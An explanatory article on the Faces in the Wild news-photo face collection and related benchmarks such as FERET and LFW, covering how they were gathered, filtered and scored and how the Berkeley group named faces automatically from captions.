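# Faces in the Wild and the web-scraped face benchmarks that followed it

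## What do face benchmarks measure, and why did researchers turn to photographs from the web?

Faces in the Wild is a collection of 30,281 face images that a group of computer scientists, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, cut out of captioned Yahoo News photographs in the early 2000s. They used a program to match the faces to names in the captions. In 2007, some of the same researchers helped turn the raw photographs into a hand-checked benchmark, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which remained the standard test of face recognition for about a decade. Much larger datasets followed. Their makers scraped them from the web, gathering pictures from websites, usually with a program, without asking the people pictured.

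A face benchmark is a fixed set of images with known answers, plus a rule for scoring a system's guesses. The score means little unless the reader knows which task the benchmark tests and where its photographs came from.

### Four tasks

People use "face recognition" for at least four tasks, two of which don't involve identity. Face detection finds the faces in a picture and draws a box around each. Attribute classification predicts characteristics such as age, sex or expression. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of more than a hundred face datasets, calls this facial analysis. A system can predict age well and still be useless for telling people apart.

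Verification is the one-to-one task of deciding whether two face images show the same person. A passport gate does this when it compares a traveller with the photograph in the passport. LFW sets the same problem, which its makers, Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, call pair matching in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*. Identification is the one-to-many task of searching a gallery of many people for the person in a given image (the probe). Police officers do this when they run a suspect's picture against a book of mugshots. Terminology varies in the literature, and Huang and colleagues use "face verification" for the one-to-many task.

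Good results on verification do not guarantee good results on identification. Suppose a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a hundred. When it checks identities at a door, it admits one impostor in a hundred. If the same system, at the same setting, searches a gallery of 1,196 people, the size the US government used in a 1996 test, each search returns about twelve wrong names. *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, the LFW website, similarly warns that it is very difficult to extrapolate from verification to one-to-many recognition.

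### From resemblance to decision

A program compares faces by using numbers to describe each one. Woodrow Bledsoe, who made the first computer attempt in 1964, used a list of distances between facial features. According to Raji and Fried, he could process only about 40 pictures an hour. Later systems computed the numbers from the pixels instead. In the eigenface method, which many researchers used in the 1990s, the programmer aligns several hundred training faces and applies principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique that finds the patterns of light and dark along which the faces differ most. Any new face is then roughly a weighted sum of those patterns, and the weights describe the face.

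Phillips, Moon and colleagues (1998), in *The FERET Evaluation Methodology for Face-Recognition Algorithms*, built a version of this as a baseline for the 1996 government test. Their program learned from 500 faces and kept 200 patterns, so each face became a list of 200 numbers, and the distance between two faces was the sum of the absolute differences between their lists. Researchers now call such a list an embedding. Current systems learn theirs with neural networks, but the aim is still to place similar faces close together.

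An embedding yields a similarity score for any two images. To turn that score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold, the score at or above which the system declares a match. Two rates measure the system's errors. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostor pairs (images of two different people) that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine pairs (two images of one person) that it wrongly declares different people.

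Take ten pairs of each kind, with invented scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

- Genuine pairs: 91, 88, 84, 79, 75, 71, 66, 58, 52, 41
- Impostor pairs: 62, 55, 47, 43, 38, 33, 29, 24, 18, 12

| Threshold | Impostor pairs declared a match | FMR | Genuine pairs rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 55 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 65 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 3 of 10 | 30% |

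As the threshold rises, the FMR falls or stays the same, and the FNMR rises or stays the same. No threshold removes both kinds of error, because the two lists overlap (one pair of strangers scores 62, and one genuine pair scores only 41). A better embedding would reduce the overlap, while moving the threshold only changes which errors occur. Thresholds of 40 and 55 both get 16 of the 20 pairs right, so a benchmark that reports only accuracy would score them the same, at 80%, even though every error at 40 is a false match.

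At 55 the two rates coincide, and researchers often quote that figure, the equal error rate, as a one-number summary. Rizvi, Phillips and Moon (1998), in *The FERET Verification Testing Protocol for Face Recognition Algorithms*, use it to compare systems while pointing out that the right balance depends on the application. (Their scores are distances, so a smaller number means a closer match and the rule runs the other way.)

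### Photographs made to order

Before researchers took face photographs from the web, they had to recruit people, arrange the lights and label the images by hand. Most recruited fewer than 50 people. They tended to report recognition rates above 95%, but each used a private set of images, so nobody could tell whose method was better.

The US Defense Department's counterdrug technology office began the Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET) in 1993 to produce systems for security, intelligence and police work, and it paid for a shared database of faces. Harry Wechsler of George Mason University directed the photography. *FERET (Face Recognition Technology) Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results* (Phillips, Rauss and Der, 1996) describes a typical session. A photographer and two assistants worked in front of a roll of neutral paper. One assistant briefed each volunteer and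 collected a signed release, and the other told the volunteer which way to turn, using marks on the wall for the standard poses. Volunteers took off their glasses. Each sitting produced at least five pictures, including two frontal ones with different expressions, and some volunteers came back months later for another sitting.

The release described the project as research on automated face recognition. It said that participation was voluntary, that coded tags would keep identities confidential, and that the pictures might appear in published reports. It did not mention sharing the pictures with other laboratories, though more than 50 researchers had access by May 1996. The Army at first distributed the pictures only within the United States because of legal doubts about people's rights to images of their own faces. The federal data catalogue still lists the collection as NIST's *Color FERET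 Database*, with restricted access. Phillips, Rauss and Der record that "some questions were raised" about the balance of age, race and sex among the volunteers, and reply that the number of people mattered more at that stage.

By July 1996, after 15 sessions, FERET held 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Raji and Fried write that $6.5 million of funding created the dataset. But NIST, the US standards institute that now keeps the images, says in its history of the programme, *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, that the research contracts, database and tests together cost "in excess of $6.5 million" through 1998. The photography alone must have cost less, though NIST gives no separate figure for it. Still, Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues (1998) wrote in *The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* that collecting a database took more time and money than most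 researchers had, which was why they shared this one.

### The case for news photographs

*Names and Faces*, by Berg, Berg and colleagues, is the fullest account of Faces in the Wild. It argues that existing datasets were probably unlike real settings, because recognition systems worked well on them but poorly in practice. Photographers had made the datasets in laboratories, so they probably lacked features of real pictures such as wide variation in lighting, colour, expression and hairstyle, and changes over time. The paper proposed using uncontrolled photographs taken for other purposes, so that a "natural" source would determine the range of poses and lighting.

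Huang and colleagues later added that researchers can imitate variety in a studio, but that doing so takes enormous labour and nobody knows what percentage of the volunteers should wear sunglasses, have beards or stand in front of a basketball court. A large collection of existing photographs already contains a mixture of such features, though Huang and colleagues concede that no single mixture suits every application and that news pictures have biases of their own.

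The Berg group's only source for the practical failures is a 2002 Wired News story about an airport face scanner. That is thin evidence, and unrepresentative photographs are only one reason an airport system might fail. If a system screens 10,000 passengers, one of whom is on a watch list, and raises a false alarm for one innocent passenger in a hundred, the staff get about a hundred alarms, at most one of them correct. They will reasonably call the system useless, even though it handles about 99% of passengers correctly. A system can have this problem even when its test photographs are representative. The FERET organisers had this situation in mind when they included a test with only 25 people in the gallery and 204 strangers among the probes. They also stated that their tests measured laboratory performance and left out the problems of a fielded system, such as speed.

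The group's own measurements are better evidence. They picked 3,076 of their news faces, showing 241 people, and removed the wrongly named ones by hand. They used half the people for training and half for testing. With one gallery image per person, a PCA baseline named 9.4% of the test faces correctly. Adding linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the training names to favour differences between people over differences among pictures of the same person, raised that to 17%. With three gallery images per person, PCA alone scored 15.4% and PCA with LDA scored 27.4%. Guessing among roughly 120 people would succeed less than 1% of the time, so the baselines did better than chance, but such baselines usually scored 80–90% on other datasets. This matters because Phillips and Newton, whom the group cite, had found that a simple baseline's score on a dataset largely predicts how a serious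 system will do on it.

The news faces were hard, but a low score on them doesn't show that they were representative. A press photographer chooses the moment and focuses on the subject, and the Berg group's software then kept only large faces that looked more or less towards the camera. An airport camera offers neither advantage. News photographs are plausibly closer to everyday conditions than photographs of volunteers against a paper backdrop, but nobody had measured how much closer.

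The contrast with the laboratory was also less stark than the argument implies, because FERET had already exposed much of the weakness. In the 1996 test, Phillips, Moon and colleagues split the gallery into groups of about 200 people and averaged the results of ten algorithms. When both pictures of a person came from the same session, the algorithms ranked the right person first for 80% to 94% of probes, depending on the group. When the pictures came from different days, they did so for only 24% to 69%.

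### What a studio can still do better

A controlled dataset can show *why* a system fails. For 200 of the FERET sets, the photographers took an extra frontal picture on the same day with a different camera and different lighting. Nobody had aged or changed their hair in the meantime. Rizvi and colleagues report these equal error rates, averaged over the algorithms:

| Second picture of the person | Average equal error rate |
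|---|---|
| Same session, different expression | 4% |
| Same day, different camera and lighting | 16% |
| Another sitting, any interval | 19% |
| Another sitting, at least a year later | 23% |

A change of equipment and light on a single day quadrupled the error. Researchers could not have isolated this effect with a collection of news photographs, because two pictures of the same politician may differ in camera, light, pose and year all at once.

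FERET was only partly controlled, though, so the causes of error are still hard to separate. The camera and the lighting changed together. The crew also rebuilt the set for every session, and Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues judged that the resulting changes in lighting made the 1995 test harder than the passage of time did. The 1996 results are consistent with that judgment. In two of the groups, the pictures were taken about ten months apart on average, yet the algorithms ranked the right person first for 24% of probes in one group and 52% in the other.

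Stricter designs separate the factors. The FERET team digitally darkened some images, shrank others, and reversed the contrast of people's clothes to detect algorithms that relied on clothing. Face Recognition Homepage's *Databases*, a catalogue of such collections, lists several that go further. Carnegie Mellon's PIE database has 68 people in 13 poses, under 43 lighting conditions and with 4 expressions. In FRAV3D, a Spanish set of 106 people, only one parameter changes between captures. Yale's Face Database B has just ten people, each photographed in 9 poses under 64 lights, which gives 576 conditions per person. A researcher can hold the face and pose fixed and measure how much a score falls as the light moves.

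## What is in Faces in the Wild, and how were its pictures collected?

Faces in the Wild contains faces from news photographs, and nobody controlled the lighting or pose for the dataset. The Berkeley group saved captioned photographs as news agencies released them, then kept only the faces its software could handle. This filtering discarded far more than it kept, so both the software and the press shaped the collection.

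The collecting began in February 2002. About a year later, Edwards, White and Forsyth reported in *Words and Pictures in the News* that they were gathering 800 to 1,500 photographs a day from Reuters and the Associated Press, and had more than 410,000. This is almost certainly the same collection that the group's later work says came from Yahoo News. *Words and Pictures in the News* doesn't mention Yahoo News, but one of its sample captions contains the stray text "(news - web sites)", as does a caption in the later work.

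The later papers report a total of about half a million photographs from roughly two years, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier report. Even 800 photographs a day would come to more than 580,000 in two years, and the first year alone had brought in over 410,000. The group doesn't explain the discrepancy. The program may have stopped for long periods, or the group may have removed duplicates before recounting.

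### From half a million photographs to 30,281 faces

Berg and colleagues describe three filters:

| Filter | Faces left | Faces removed |
|---|---|---|
| A detector finds a large, clear face | 44,773 | No count |
| A second program can align the face to a standard pose | 34,623 | 10,150 (23%) |
| The caption contains at least one name | 30,281 | 4,342 (13%) |

The detector accounted for most of the reduction, leaving about one face for every eleven photographs. Edwards and colleagues had found that the vast majority of the photographs were of people, so most of the people in them never entered the collection.

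The detector had been trained on images of faces and of other things. It computes the wavelet coefficients of a patch of a photograph, which measure how brightness changes across the patch at different scales, and uses them to estimate how likely the patch is to be a face. The group kept a detection only if it scored well and measured at least 86 by 86 pixels. Both conditions favour the person the photographer was aiming at, because faces in the background are usually too small and too blurred to pass.

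The next program corrected tilt and scale. The group marked the features of 150 faces by hand and used them to train five small classifiers to detect the corners of the eyes, the corners of the mouth and the tip of the nose. For each new face, the program finds the most likely position of each feature, then shifts, rotates and stretches the image until the features are as near as possible to standard positions. It adjusts this fit step by step, since a slightly worse match at the nose may allow a much better one at the eyes. The program then scores the final fit, and the group dropped the faces that scored poorly.

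According to Berg and colleagues, this mostly removed the detector's mistakes, patches of picture that were not faces. They don't say how many of the 10,150 were real faces. A hand over the mouth or dark glasses can hide the features that the program needs, so it probably rejected some real faces too, and those would have been among the hardest to recognise. Alignment also erases real differences in face size, because it stretches every remaining face to one template. The group judged alignment worthwhile because it removed more irrelevant variation than useful variation.

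The last filter requires a name in the caption because the group's method names a face by choosing among the names there. The name need not belong to the person in the picture. One man stayed in the collection because the software had identified "al Qaeda" in his caption as a name.

Berg, Berg and colleagues report a different total in *Names and Faces in the News*. They began with the same 44,773 and 34,623 faces, but found names by a different method and kept only faces whose captions had four names or fewer, which left 27,742. All these totals come from the same photographs at different stages of filtering.

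The group thought its dataset was comparable in size to the biggest laboratory collections, or larger. That is true of the number of people, about 3,000 compared with 1,199 in FERET, but less true of the number of images. The list of face databases that Huang and colleagues published with LFW includes Carnegie Mellon's PIE, with 41,368 images of 68 people, and CAS-PEAL, a Chinese studio collection with 99,594 images of 1,040 people.

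### What the pictures show

The same politician appears under daylight, tungsten lamps and coloured stage lights, and camera settings and later editing change the colours further. Expressions vary widely. Spectacles and moustaches are common, and there may be a few wigs. Some faces are pictures of pictures, such as posters and the identikit portraits police assemble from witnesses' descriptions. Marilyn Monroe appears in black and white. Saddam Hussein appears both in reasonable detail and at very low resolution.

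People's appearance also changes over time, which the group counted as one of the collection's advantages over a studio set. The pictures span a modest period because collecting lasted only about two years, though news outlets also use archive photographs. The news that Claudia Schiffer had had a baby in January 2003, for example, ran with a year-old photograph.

Faces in the Wild contains many copies of the same pictures. Berg and colleagues attribute them to the way agencies and editors prepare news pictures. As earlier work by Edwards and colleagues shows, somebody between the agency and the reader may crop a photograph, compress it, add a border or print text over it, and each version becomes a new file. Edwards and colleagues wrote a program to find such copies. It shrinks every picture to 128 by 128 pixels, computes wavelet coefficients for each colour, and keeps the 64 largest as a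 signature. Two pictures count as copies if their average colours agree and at least 42 coefficients match. The program often recognised copies despite borders and crops that changed up to a tenth of the pixels, but two similar-looking crops could get different results. When they ran it on articles from the BBC and CNN, more than 10% shared a picture with another article. One photograph of an oil-soaked cormorant illustrated a whole series of reports on a spill off Spain. The group may have used this program on the face collection, but many copies remained.

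A few people appear in a lot of the pictures and a great many appear in only a few, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. President Bush is one of the common faces. One of the rare ones is Dr Nikola of Poriah Hospital in northern Israel, who was in the news in July 2003 holding up a fork that a woman had swallowed.

Berg and colleagues never publish the full distribution of images per person, but they report that the 23 most frequent people have more than 200 images each. Those 23 account for at least 4,600 of the 30,281 faces, so less than 1% of the people supply at least 15% of the pictures. In the 2004 paper, the group describes deleting every name with fewer than three images at one point, which shrank the collection from 27,742 faces to 19,355. About 30% of the faces were therefore filed under names with only one or two images.

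Those 8,387 faces must have had at least 4,194 names between them, which is already more than the 3,000 people the group reports. Many of the rare "names" were surely not additional people. The software treated "Donald Rumsfeld" and "Defense Donald Rumsfeld" as two names until a later step merged them, and it also filed faces under "United Nations". Berg and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 3,000, and it is best taken as a rough estimate.

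Naming errors alone do not explain the long tail, however. For LFW, Huang and colleagues went back to the raw photographs, used a different detector and checked the names by hand, and 4,069 of the resulting 5,749 people still had only one image. They also removed repeated copies, so these figures are not a recount of the Berkeley faces.

### Why there are almost no side views

Press photographers take plenty of profiles, but the collection has hardly any because the detector could not find faces in profile or even in three-quarter view. According to Berg and colleagues, detectors of the time generally either handled only frontal faces or became much less reliable as the head turned.

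They speculated that their method would also work with a detector that found faces at any angle, though they could not predict how much accuracy it would lose. They expected the loss to be small in a very large collection, because each person would appear from many angles, often in pictures that were easy to identify, and those pictures would help identify the rest. They thought the problem would be much harder with a smaller collection.

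Huang and colleagues report that LFW, too, has few side views and few faces seen from above or below, even though they ran a different detector, Viola–Jones, on the raw photographs.

### How natural is the "natural" source?

The missing profiles bear directly on the group's case for letting a "natural" source set the range of conditions. Berg and colleagues give the example of upside-down faces. A dataset designed to cover every pose may include many of them, and researchers may then spend their effort on a problem that hardly ever arises. If the source determines how often each condition appears, common conditions count for more. The group believed that programs developed with such data would, in the long run, work better in everyday settings.

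The detector, not the source of the pictures, set the range of poses and the size of the faces in Faces in the Wild. The reasoning about frequencies is sound, but it doesn't account for this.

News photographs follow conventions, so these pictures were not a sample of everyday life even before software processed them. In their earlier paper, Edwards and colleagues called news photographs "quite stylized" in their choice of subject, placement and technique. A lone subject generally stands in the centre of the frame, and two people stand at equal distances to the left and right of it. A basketball player will most likely have the ball. The photographer blurs the background to make the subject stand out. Edwards and Forsyth also co-wrote the papers that present the collection as more realistic than laboratory sets, so the group knew about these conventions. They found them useful, because a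 program can more easily interpret a predictable picture with a predictable caption.

The choice of events is just as selective. The captions that Berg and colleagues print as typical come from the White House Rose Garden, a tennis tournament in Tokyo, a film premiere in London and the aftermath of a debate between candidates for governor of California. Most of the people pictured expected cameras, and many will have dressed and posed for them. Agencies also choose which frames to send out, and they are unlikely to pick one in which the subject's face is too dark to make out. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that few of the photographs were taken in extreme or very low light. Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) acknowledged the same shortage of poorly lit photographs in a later version of the LFW paper. The benchmark's website, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, now also carries a warning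 that many groups are not well represented.

Berg and colleagues also cited the dataset's long tail as a sign of realism. At an airport, they wrote, cameras would record a few people, such as guards and airline staff, very often and most people rarely, so a recognition system should be able to cope with that pattern. The airport curve may well have a similar shape, though they give no figures for it. But hundreds of photographers have caught the most frequent faces in the news in hundreds of places, while a security guard passes the same camera under the same lamp every morning. A system could learn a great deal about how the president's face varies without learning anything that helps with the guard, or with a passenger who walks through once.

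Pictures from a natural source also link people with places, so a tennis player tends to appear on a tennis court, in tennis clothes. *Labeled Faces in the Wild: A Survey* describes an experiment in which people judged whether pairs of LFW images showed the same person, with the faces cut out, leaving only parts of the hair, body and background. They got 94.27% right, compared with about half for guessing. The background doesn't explain the whole result, because hair is a legitimate clue and many of the people pictured were celebrities. But *LFWcrop Face Dataset*, which presents a version of LFW trimmed to the face, raises the concern that programs could use backgrounds to get unrealistically high scores. The Berkeley group had avoided most of this problem in its own work by cropping each image to the eyes, nose and mouth before comparing faces.

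Huang and colleagues conceded that no single mixture of conditions suits every use. The mixture in a press agency's pictures best suits recognising people in press photographs.

### Dates and names

The collection was first published in 2004, when the group presented *Names and Faces in the News* at CVPR, a computer vision conference held in Washington from 27 June to 2 July. The paper's abstract describes the faces as captured "in the wild". The total of 30,281 comes from a second 2004 paper, *Who's in the Picture?*, in which Berg, Berg and colleagues changed the last filter. The longer *Names and Faces* repeats that total. It is undated but cites work from 2006, so the group cannot have finished it before then.

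Some people date the collection to 2005, probably because researchers often cite conference proceedings by the year of printing, which tends to be a year after the meeting. *Who's In the Picture* is in volume 17 of the proceedings of NIPS, a machine learning conference. The official listing dates that volume to 2004, the year of the meeting, but researchers who go by the year of printing give 2005. Berg and colleagues follow the same practice in their own reference list, where they date volume 15 to 2003 although it belongs to the 2002 meeting. Ferencz, Learned-Miller and Malik also used some of the photographs in 2005 to test a method for deciding whether two images show the same object, according to a survey by Learned-Miller and colleagues.

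The name "Faces in the Wild" was informal. None of the group's papers has it as a title, and in 2007 Huang and colleagues introduced it as the name people had been using for the Berkeley data.

### Was LFW the first face dataset from the web?

LFW's photographs came from Faces in the Wild, which the Berkeley group had already gathered from a website. LFW therefore can't have been the first face dataset from the web, although writers often call it that.

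Michael Fink built another earlier collection, Caltech 10k Web Faces, while visiting the California Institute of Technology. According to Caltech, he typed common given names into Google Image Search and gathered the results with a script by Rob Fergus. The collection has 10,524 faces in 7,092 images, including portraits and group pictures. For each frontal face, a file gives the positions of the eyes, the nose and the centre of the mouth. Profiles and very small or blurry faces have no labels, so this collection also covers side views poorly.

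Fink's collection does not identify the people in its pictures. A search for a given name returns many different people, and the name was only a way of finding faces. Researchers could therefore use the pictures to test programs that detect or align faces, but not programs that recognise people. According to Caltech's download page, the university does not own the pictures, and anyone who wants to go beyond fair use must negotiate with the owners. The page does not mention permission from the people pictured.

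Huang and colleagues thought Fink's pictures had a mixture of ages, expressions, hairstyles and lighting similar to LFW's, with more background around each face. They did not measure this, but their impression slightly favours the web as a source, because Fink reached a similar variety without using the press agencies.

Fink finished the collection before LFW appeared, probably by 2005. Its formal citation, Fink and Perona (2022), *Caltech Webfaces*, has a later date because it refers to a deposit made in a data archive years afterward. Huang and colleagues had already listed the collection in 2007, citing a 2005 conference paper, Angelova, Abu-Mostafa and Perona's *Pruning Training Sets for Learning of Object Categories*, which tests a way of removing bad examples from face data.

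Ricky Houghton took faces from the web before the Berkeley group did. Berg and colleagues describe his 1999 project, which combined television video, transcripts and web pages into a database of named faces. LFW contributed hand-checked names for the Berkeley photographs and a fixed list of pairs to compare.

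## How were the faces named without anyone labelling them?

A news caption usually names somebody in the photograph, so the Berkeley group's program only had to choose among the few names in each face's caption, rather than among thousands of people. If none of the names fitted, it could leave the face unnamed. It chose by comparing faces across the whole collection. If a minister appears beside a stranger in one picture and alone in another, the second picture helps the program work out which face in the first is the minister's. People did a little of the work, such as marking the eyes, nose and mouth on 150 faces, but nobody labelled any of the 30,281 faces with a name.

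The captions are only a rough guide to whose faces are in the pictures. Ozkan and Duygulu, in *A Graph Based Approach for Naming Faces in News Photos*, counted 13,292 different strings used as names in the collection, 9,609 of which occurred only once or twice. President Bush had ten, including "George W" and "U.S. President". For 23 of the most frequently named people, they took every face from the pictures whose captions named the person. On average, only 48% of those faces belonged to that person. In an extreme case, the pictures captioned with Saddam Hussein's name contained 913 faces, of which, by their count, 74 were his and 179 were Bush's.

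### Seven ways to name two faces

One photograph in the collection shows John Furlong, the head of Vancouver's Olympic bid, celebrating in Prague in July 2003 after Vancouver won the 2010 Winter Games. The face detector found two faces, Furlong's and a colleague's. The name finder, a program that picks proper names out of text, found two names, "John Furlong" and "Winter Olympics".

Berg and colleagues let each face take at most one name and each name go to at most one face. Any face or name may also stay without a partner. That leaves seven possibilities for the Furlong picture: one with no links at all, four with a single link, and two in which both faces get a name. Guillaumin, Mensink and colleagues, in *Automatic Face Naming with Caption-based Supervision*, give the general count for F faces and N names:

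number of assignments = Σ p! × C(F, p) × C(N, p), for p from 0 to the smaller of F and N

Here p is the number of linked pairs, C(F, p) and C(N, p) are the numbers of ways to choose p faces and p names, and p! is the number of ways to pair them. With two faces and two names, the sum is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7.

The Berkeley program tried every possible assignment of names to faces. Its pictures typically had one to five faces and one to five names, and even five of each allow only 1,546 assignments. But the number grows quickly, and Guillaumin and colleagues had a picture with six faces and seven names, which allows 37,633. They avoided listing them all by treating the task as a minimum-cost matching problem, for which fast algorithms exist.

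The rule that a name goes to only one face in a picture occasionally fails, as when someone stands in front of a poster of himself. Guillaumin, Mensink and colleagues, in *Face recognition from caption-based supervision*, judged such pictures rare enough to ignore.

### Turning faces into comparable numbers

The program aligns faces by their five facial points before comparing them. The alignment is an affine transformation, which can slant the image as well as shift, rotate and stretch it, and is defined by six numbers. Five points supply ten coordinates, so an exact fit is usually impossible, and the program starts from the least-squares fit. The point detectors worked much better once the group replaced raw pixels with "geometric blur", which blurs the image more the further it is from the point being detected. A detector for the tip of the nose can then still work when the mouth is slightly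 out of place.

The aligned and cropped face is a long list of red, green and blue values. Lighting alone can make these values very different in two pictures of the same person, so the group reduced the list in two steps.

The first step, kernel principal component analysis (PCA), uses a table of similarities between every pair of images to find the main patterns of variation. Unlike ordinary PCA, it can find patterns that are not weighted sums of pixels. The drawback is the size of the table, which would have had about 1.2 billion entries for the 34,623 aligned faces.

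The group estimated most of the table with the Nyström method. It picked 1,000 images at random, compared them with one another (block A of the table) and with the other 33,623 images (block B), and estimated the remaining block as BᵀA⁻¹B. The method estimates how alike two faces are from how each compares with the same 1,000 others. This took about 35 million comparisons, or 3% of the table. The estimate is good only if the table is highly redundant, and the group never built the full table to check it against. The evidence for the estimate was indirect. A few patterns accounted for most of the variation in the sampled block, and the resulting numbers worked well in practice.

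The second step is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which requires faces already labelled by name. Those labels are what the program is meant to produce, so the group started with pictures that had one detected face and one detected name. Berg and colleagues concede that this set was fairly small and its labels imperfect, since the only name in a caption may belong to somebody outside the frame. Once the program had named the other faces, the group repeated the analysis on the larger set.

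### Alternating between names and averages

If the program knew what each person looked like, it could name the faces. If it knew the names, it could work out what each person looked like. The group's first version started with guesses and went back and forth:

1. Give each face one of the names in its caption, at random.
2. Average the faces filed under each name.
3. Move each face to whichever name in its own caption has the closest average.
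4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no face moves.

This works when the wrong faces under a name belong to many different people. Only Colin Powell's pictures resemble one another, so the average drifts towards Powell. It can easily go wrong when one other person often appears in the same captions, as Bush did in those that mentioned Saddam Hussein.

The second version gives a score to each complete assignment for a photograph. As Berg and colleagues set it out, leaving aside factors that are the same for every assignment, the score is a product of these terms:

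- for each name linked to a face, P(face | name) × P(pictured | context)
- for each name left over, 1 − P(pictured | context)
- for each face left unnamed, P(face)

P(face | name) is a bell curve centred on the person's average face, and it has the same width for everybody. P(face) is a constant, so a face that lies far from every candidate's average does better without a name. P(pictured | context) is the chance that somebody is in the photograph, judging only by where and how the name appears in the caption. (The group's longer paper prints the "not pictured" term beside the unnamed faces instead of the leftover names. That looks like a slip, because a face has no position in a caption.)

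This example uses invented numbers to show how the terms combine for the Furlong picture. P(face) is 1. Furlong's face scores 4 under his own name and 1.5 under "Winter Olympics", while his colleague's face scores 0.5 and 2 under the same two names. The caption gives "John Furlong" a 90% chance of being pictured and "Winter Olympics" a 10% chance.

| Name for Furlong's face | Name for colleague's face | Appearance alone | With caption | Share of total with caption |
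|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Furlong | none | 4 | 3.24 | 71.1% |
| John Furlong | Winter Olympics | 8 | 0.72 | 15.8% |
| none | John Furlong | 0.5 | 0.405 | 8.9% |
| none | none | 1 | 0.09 | 2.0% |
| Winter Olympics | John Furlong | 0.75 | 0.0675 | 1.5% |
| none | Winter Olympics | 2 | 0.02 | 0.4% |
| Winter Olympics | none | 1.5 | 0.015 | 0.3% |

The program would call the colleague "Winter Olympics" if it used appearance alone. When it also uses the caption, it names Furlong and leaves his colleague unnamed, as the real program did with this picture.

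The program then updates the averages, and the group tried two ways of doing this. Expectation maximisation (EM) weights every assignment by its share. In the example, Furlong's average would include his own face with a weight of 87% and his colleague's with a weight of 10%. The alternative treats the assignment in the top row as correct and ignores the other six.

EM did worse than the winner-takes-all method in every test Berg and colleagues ran, by 5 to 16 percentage points, although in theory it should do better because it doesn't discard uncertainty. They suspect that EM includes too many other people's faces in each average, and that the bell curve gives too much weight to faces far from the centre. They also point out that their test checks only the program's top choice, which is what the winner-takes-all method is trained to get right. Guillaumin and colleagues later chose the single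 best assignment too, partly because computing every share was impractical for crowded pictures. They note that this method still raises a lower bound on the likelihood, although it may not reach even a local optimum.

### Clues in the caption

One caption in the collection begins "American Jennifer Capriati returns the ball to her Ukrainian opponent Julia Vakulenko". Based on appearance, the program labelled the face Vakulenko. With the caption model, it changed the label to Capriati, because her name comes at the start and a present-tense verb follows it.

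The program derived those rules by counting how often each clue accompanied a name it had just linked to a face, and how often it accompanied a leftover name. The new counts changed the next round of assignments, which changed the counts again. The clues were the parts of speech on either side of the name, the name's position in the caption, and its distance from the nearest comma, full stop, bracket or marker such as "(L)" for left. An early position in the caption and a present-tense verb after the name were good signs that the named person was in the picture, and "(L)", "(R)" and "(C)" were somewhat good ones.

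The group combined the clues in two ways. The naive Bayes model treats them as independent:

P(pictured | all n clues) ∝ P(pictured | clue 1) × … × P(pictured | clue n) ÷ P(pictured)ⁿ⁻¹

Suppose two-thirds of the people named in captions are pictured, and each of two clues on its own gives a 90% chance that a particular person is. The formula then combines them to give about 98%. That is too high if the clues overlap, as they often will, because the first name in a caption is often the subject of its first verb. The maximum entropy model does not assume the clues are independent, and learns their weights together. It also uses words such as "shown" and "pictured" as clues.

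The caption model can work from the caption alone. To test it that way, the group marked by hand which of the people named in 430 random captions were in the pictures.

| Method | All names correct | Pictured names correct | Unpictured names correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call everyone pictured | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| Naive Bayes, EM | 76% | 95% | 56% |
| Naive Bayes, single best assignment | 84% | 87% | 76% |
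| Maximum entropy, single best assignment | 86% | 91% | 75% |

The EM row contains a mistake. If 67% of the names were pictured, getting 95% of those and 56% of the others right would give about 82% overall, not 76%. The overall figures in the other rows are correct to within rounding. The best model's 86% is impressive for a program trained on its own guesses, though it still classed a quarter of the people who were not pictured as pictured.

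Most of the errors involved names near the end of a caption. One caption about the food company Kraft mentions the lawyer Stephen Joseph only in its second sentence, and the model marked him as absent even though the words "shown above" come right after his name.

The group also tried using "(L)" to link a name to the face on the left of the picture. This raised accuracy by just 0.3%. Only about a tenth of the names had such a marker, and the program already got most of those right.

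### How many of the names were right?

To test the whole system, the group picked 1,000 faces at random and labelled them by hand. The right answer was "no name" if the person's name was not in the caption, or if the name finder had missed it.

| Method | EM | Single best assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA, no caption model | 37% | 53% |
| Kernel PCA and LDA, no caption model | 56% | 67% |
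| The same with naive Bayes caption model | 72% | 77% |
| The same with maximum entropy caption model | not reported | 78% |

Berg and colleagues print a standard deviation beside each figure, such as "78 ± .04%", which they got by splitting the test faces into ten batches of 100. Deviations that small are impossible because accuracy on 100 faces is always a whole percentage. If nine batches agreed and the tenth differed by one face, the deviation would already be 0.3 points. At this level of accuracy, chance alone should produce a deviation of about 4 points (the square root of 0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 100 is 0.041). They almost certainly calculated 0.04 as a fraction and then added a percent sign.

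If the 78% covers all 1,000 faces, its margin of error is about 2.6 points either way. The caption model added 10 or 11 points, well beyond chance, and removed about a third of the remaining mistakes. The one-point gap between the two caption models is only about ten faces, and Berg and colleagues treat the models as roughly equal.

Other researchers' reconstructions support the general level of accuracy that the Berkeley group reported, if not the exact number. Guillaumin and colleagues rebuilt the method without the caption clues and got 51.7% on a small set of 1,183 faces from the same source, well short of the Berkeley group's 67% for appearance alone. They expected a larger collection to help. Their later paper tested a similar model on 14,827 hand-labelled faces, and it handled 10,927 (74%) correctly. This fits the Berkeley group's conjecture that a big collection contains more easy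 pictures, which help with the hard ones. But the later test also used different facial features and favoured people who were often in the news, so size may not explain the whole improvement.

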